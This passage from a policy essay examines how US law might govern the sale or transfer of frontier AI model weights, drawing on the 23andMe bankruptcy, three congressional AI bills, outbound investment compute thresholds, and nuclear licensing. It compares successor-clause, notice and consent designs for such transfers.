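The genetic testing company 23andMe, which held data on about 15 million people, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor, as ombudsman, and in June it approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit run by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki. TTAM agreed to honour the existing privacy policies, let customers delete their data and create a privacy advisory board. It also promised not to transfer the genetic data in a later sale or bankruptcy unless the recipient accepted the same terms. OpenAI's agreement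 with California has no similar clause requiring a future buyer to accept its terms.

Selling a failed developer's model weights would require an ombudsman with more power than the one bankruptcy law now provides. The existing ombudsman deals only with consumers' personal information, gives advice that does not bind the judge, and may start work as little as seven days before the hearing. By then the security team might have left and several bidders might have examined the model. An ombudsman for model weights should start on the day of the filing, list every copy, and have the power to stop anyone from making another. The estate would have to pay for security before it paid most creditors, and lenders would resist this.

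Lenders might also claim the weights if the developer had pledged them as security for a loan. Under 10 CFR 50.81, a lender can take a nuclear reactor as collateral but cannot take possession of it until the NRC has licensed the lender or approved a transfer to someone else. Congress could write the same rule for weights, and lenders would know about it before they made the loan.

### The three bills in Congress

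By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet official safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal standards.

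Neither that comparison nor the announcement of the SAFE outline, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions what happens when a developer is sold. The bills may still have a clause on this, since summaries can omit one. The earlier version of FRONTIER, introduced in July, shows why they would need it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. This wording nearly matches California's and New York's, and leaves the same gap for a company that buys finished weights. Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders that suspend or restrict a frontier developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).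 Unless a rule treats the buyer as a developer, the Secretary might be unable to use section 8 against the company that holds the dangerous model.

The July text also requires a large developer's framework to explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer", but this doesn't cover an authorised sale. The bill defines deployment much as California does, leaving out transfers made mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A buyer that wanted to train the weights further could therefore argue that the seller had deployed nothing and owed no disclosure.

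As in California, a purchase of the whole company could add duties. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. If those figures reach $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it counts as very large and must undergo assessments by a licensed outside verifier. Officials would recalculate these totals each month, so a small laboratory could move up a tier within weeks of joining a big company. If it had no framework, it would then have 90 days to publish one. The definition of affiliate is oddly drafted, though. Read literally, it covers only companies that control each other through an intermediary, so a buyer that owned the laboratory directly could argue that it was not an affiliate.

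The July text does require the regulator to revoke an outside verifier's licence if a material change compromises the verifier's independence from the AI industry, which should cover a takeover by a developer. Since the drafters have already considered changes at verifiers, they could fairly easily add a rule on takeovers of the developers being examined.

Whether a buyer would need a new approval under the MONITOR Act depends on what the approval covers. If it covers the model alone, a buyer could rely on the seller's approval while dismissing the staff who monitor the model for misuse. If it covers the model only in the hands of a named company, as a reactor licence covers a reactor, the buyer would need a new one. Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would at least be inside the company and might notice a new owner's changes at once, if the model stayed there.

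The sponsors could deal with this soon. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so all three will have to be reintroduced after 3 January 2027. Beyer said in November that his group was still seeking comments on its text.

### A deal rule based on training compute

The United States already has one rule that regulates deals according to how much computing power was used to train a model. The outbound investment programme, in force since January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. CFIUS, by contrast, reviews foreign acquisitions and investments in the United States.

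| Chinese company's AI system | Rule for an American investor |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations, and not prohibited | Notify the Treasury |
| Built only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited at any size |

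An investment in a Chinese model like the 70-billion-parameter one that fell below the EU's threshold, at about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, would usually require a notification. If the model used ten times as much computing, the investment would be illegal. The lower limit for biological data is useful because a specialised model may be dangerous at a smaller size.

Congress wrote the US outbound investment security programme into law in December 2025. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of the Treasury proposed new rules for it, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), with comments due by 7 December. The proposal would still require notification of some deals and ban others, and it keeps some of the current definitions. The Treasury had received only around 100 notifications in about 21 months, covering chips and AI together, so a numerical trigger need not overwhelm officials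 with filings. That count excludes deals that investors dropped because of the rule.

The programme is a weaker model for what should happen once a deal meets the threshold. Investors notify the Treasury up to 30 days after closing, and officials do not approve individual deals or attach conditions to them. A rule for frontier weights could use the programme's numerical thresholds, but it would need to require notice before the transfer and allow the threshold to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. The July FRONTIER text lets the regulator raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

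### Three designs, tested on three deals

Congress could add a transfer rule to any of these bills in roughly three ways.

A successor clause would give the seller's duties to whoever acquires the model. New York's repealed version did not bind a buyer if the seller kept any rights in the model. A better clause would bind everyone who obtains a copy of the weights and the right to run or alter it, and the seller would remain bound for any copy it keeps. Such a clause would not require an official decision or delay the deal.

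A notice rule would require the companies to tell the AI regulator about a change of control some weeks before closing, and to keep the model weights where they are until then. The regulator could inspect the security arrangements and use any general powers it had, but it could not block the deal.

A consent rule would forbid the transfer of a model until the regulator had found the buyer fit to hold it, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with reactors.

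The table tries each design on a kind of deal that has already escaped or strained existing reviews.

| Deal | Successor clause | Notice rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-control merger (SpaceX and xAI) | Adds nothing: xAI keeps its duties | Works only if a new parent company counts as a change | Same, but could also require the buyer to keep safety staff |
| Licence-and-hire deal (Microsoft and Inflection) | Binds the buyer for its copy; seller may lack staff to comply | Works if licences of weights count | Can stop the copy from moving, but not the staff |
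| Data-centre sale (Aligned) | Adds nothing: the owner has no model duties to pass on | Useful if the developer must report a new landlord | Possible only if data centres need a licence too |

Whether a common-control merger needs consent depends on how the law defines a transfer. Nuclear law would probably require it, since even Holtec's internal transfer needed consent. The FCC has a shorter process for "pro forma" reorganisations that leave the same person in charge, and this seems a better model for AI. A merger like SpaceX's could then need only a brief filing naming who would run safety testing afterwards, with a full review only if those people or the location of the model weights were going to change.

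No transfer rule works well against a licence-and-hire deal, because researchers are free to change jobs. Nuclear law deals with the loss of staff separately, by requiring a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift, whoever owns the plant. An AI law could likewise require a developer to keep enough qualified evaluators for the models it runs, and to stop releasing new models when it has too few. Under such a law, Inflection would have had to rebuild its team or give up frontier work, and a buyer would have had some reason not to hire all of its evaluators.

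Requiring consent for data-centre sales would be excessive for most buildings. Aligned's 51 campuses may hold the weights of many models or of none, and thieves could use a public licence to identify the sites that hold them. A simpler rule would make the developer responsible for approving every site that stores its weights and for telling the regulator, in confidence, when one gets a new owner. The developer would then have to negotiate a right to be notified of a change of ownership in its lease.

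Any of the bills should include a successor clause, since it places very little burden on honest companies and closes the largest gap. The choice between notice and consent is harder. A notice rule suits a regulator that can already order tests or block a dangerous release, as the SAFE draft proposes, because that regulator mostly needs to know who the new owner is. Consent makes more sense for the weights themselves, since an order issued after the transfer would come too late.

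### Delay, politics and fairness

Business groups object that reviews already take too long. The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that significant American merger investigations averaged 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016. It gives the example of Verisk, which dropped its purchase of the software company AccuLynx in December 2025 because the FTC had not finished its review within the time the deal allowed. The association represents small technology companies, whose founders and investors usually get their money back by selling the company. It says acquisitions account for more than 90% of start-up exits.

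The averages cover only the minority of deals that officials investigate closely, and few start-ups have trained a frontier model. But the association also argues that slow reviews have pushed companies into licence-and-hire deals. If Congress required consent for takeovers but not for licences, buyers would have another reason to hire the staff and license a copy of the weights instead of buying the company. Delay can also be dangerous, since a developer that is running out of money may stop paying for security while officials review the takeover that would rescue it.

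Congress could avoid much of the delay by letting the deal close on schedule while keeping the model's weights on a separate system, as in the custody terms for a single sale. A slow decision would then postpone the buyer's use of the model in its own products but would not put the whole deal at risk. Buyers would still pay less for a company if they could not use its main asset immediately, so the law should set a deadline for the decision.

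The Skydance case makes the objection about political misuse hard to dismiss. All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose leaders the President can remove at will. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask whether political or industry pressure influenced the department's decisions on chip exports, and perhaps to examine AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations towards the White House ballroom. A company waiting for permission to close a sale would be an obvious target for political pressure, including requests for donations.

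The best way to keep a licence from being used as leverage is to limit the regulator to a short list of questions, closer to the NRC's than the FCC's: whether the buyer can protect the weights to the required standard, whether it has the people and money to run the required tests, and whether it has broken earlier safety duties. The regulator would have to publish its reasons for a refusal, with secrets removed, and a court could review them. The statute should also forbid conditions about the political slant of a model's output. These limits would rule out some useful conditions that nobody has thought of yet, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

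Developers that sell could still complain of unfair treatment. If Marram, the invented developer, had to keep a strict framework because a chipmaker bought it, while a rival that never sold could drop its own at any time, their duties would depend more on whether they had been sold than on how much danger they posed. The law might also discourage a struggling developer from selling to a more careful one. Reactor operators can't complain of unfair treatment in this way, because they all need a licence and a sale passes on duties they all share.

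A consent rule is therefore hard to defend until general safety standards exist. But most of the SAFE draft would not take effect for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, and a developer could be sold several times before then. A successor clause could apply from the day the law was signed, because it would only make buyers take on the duties that state law already imposes on sellers.
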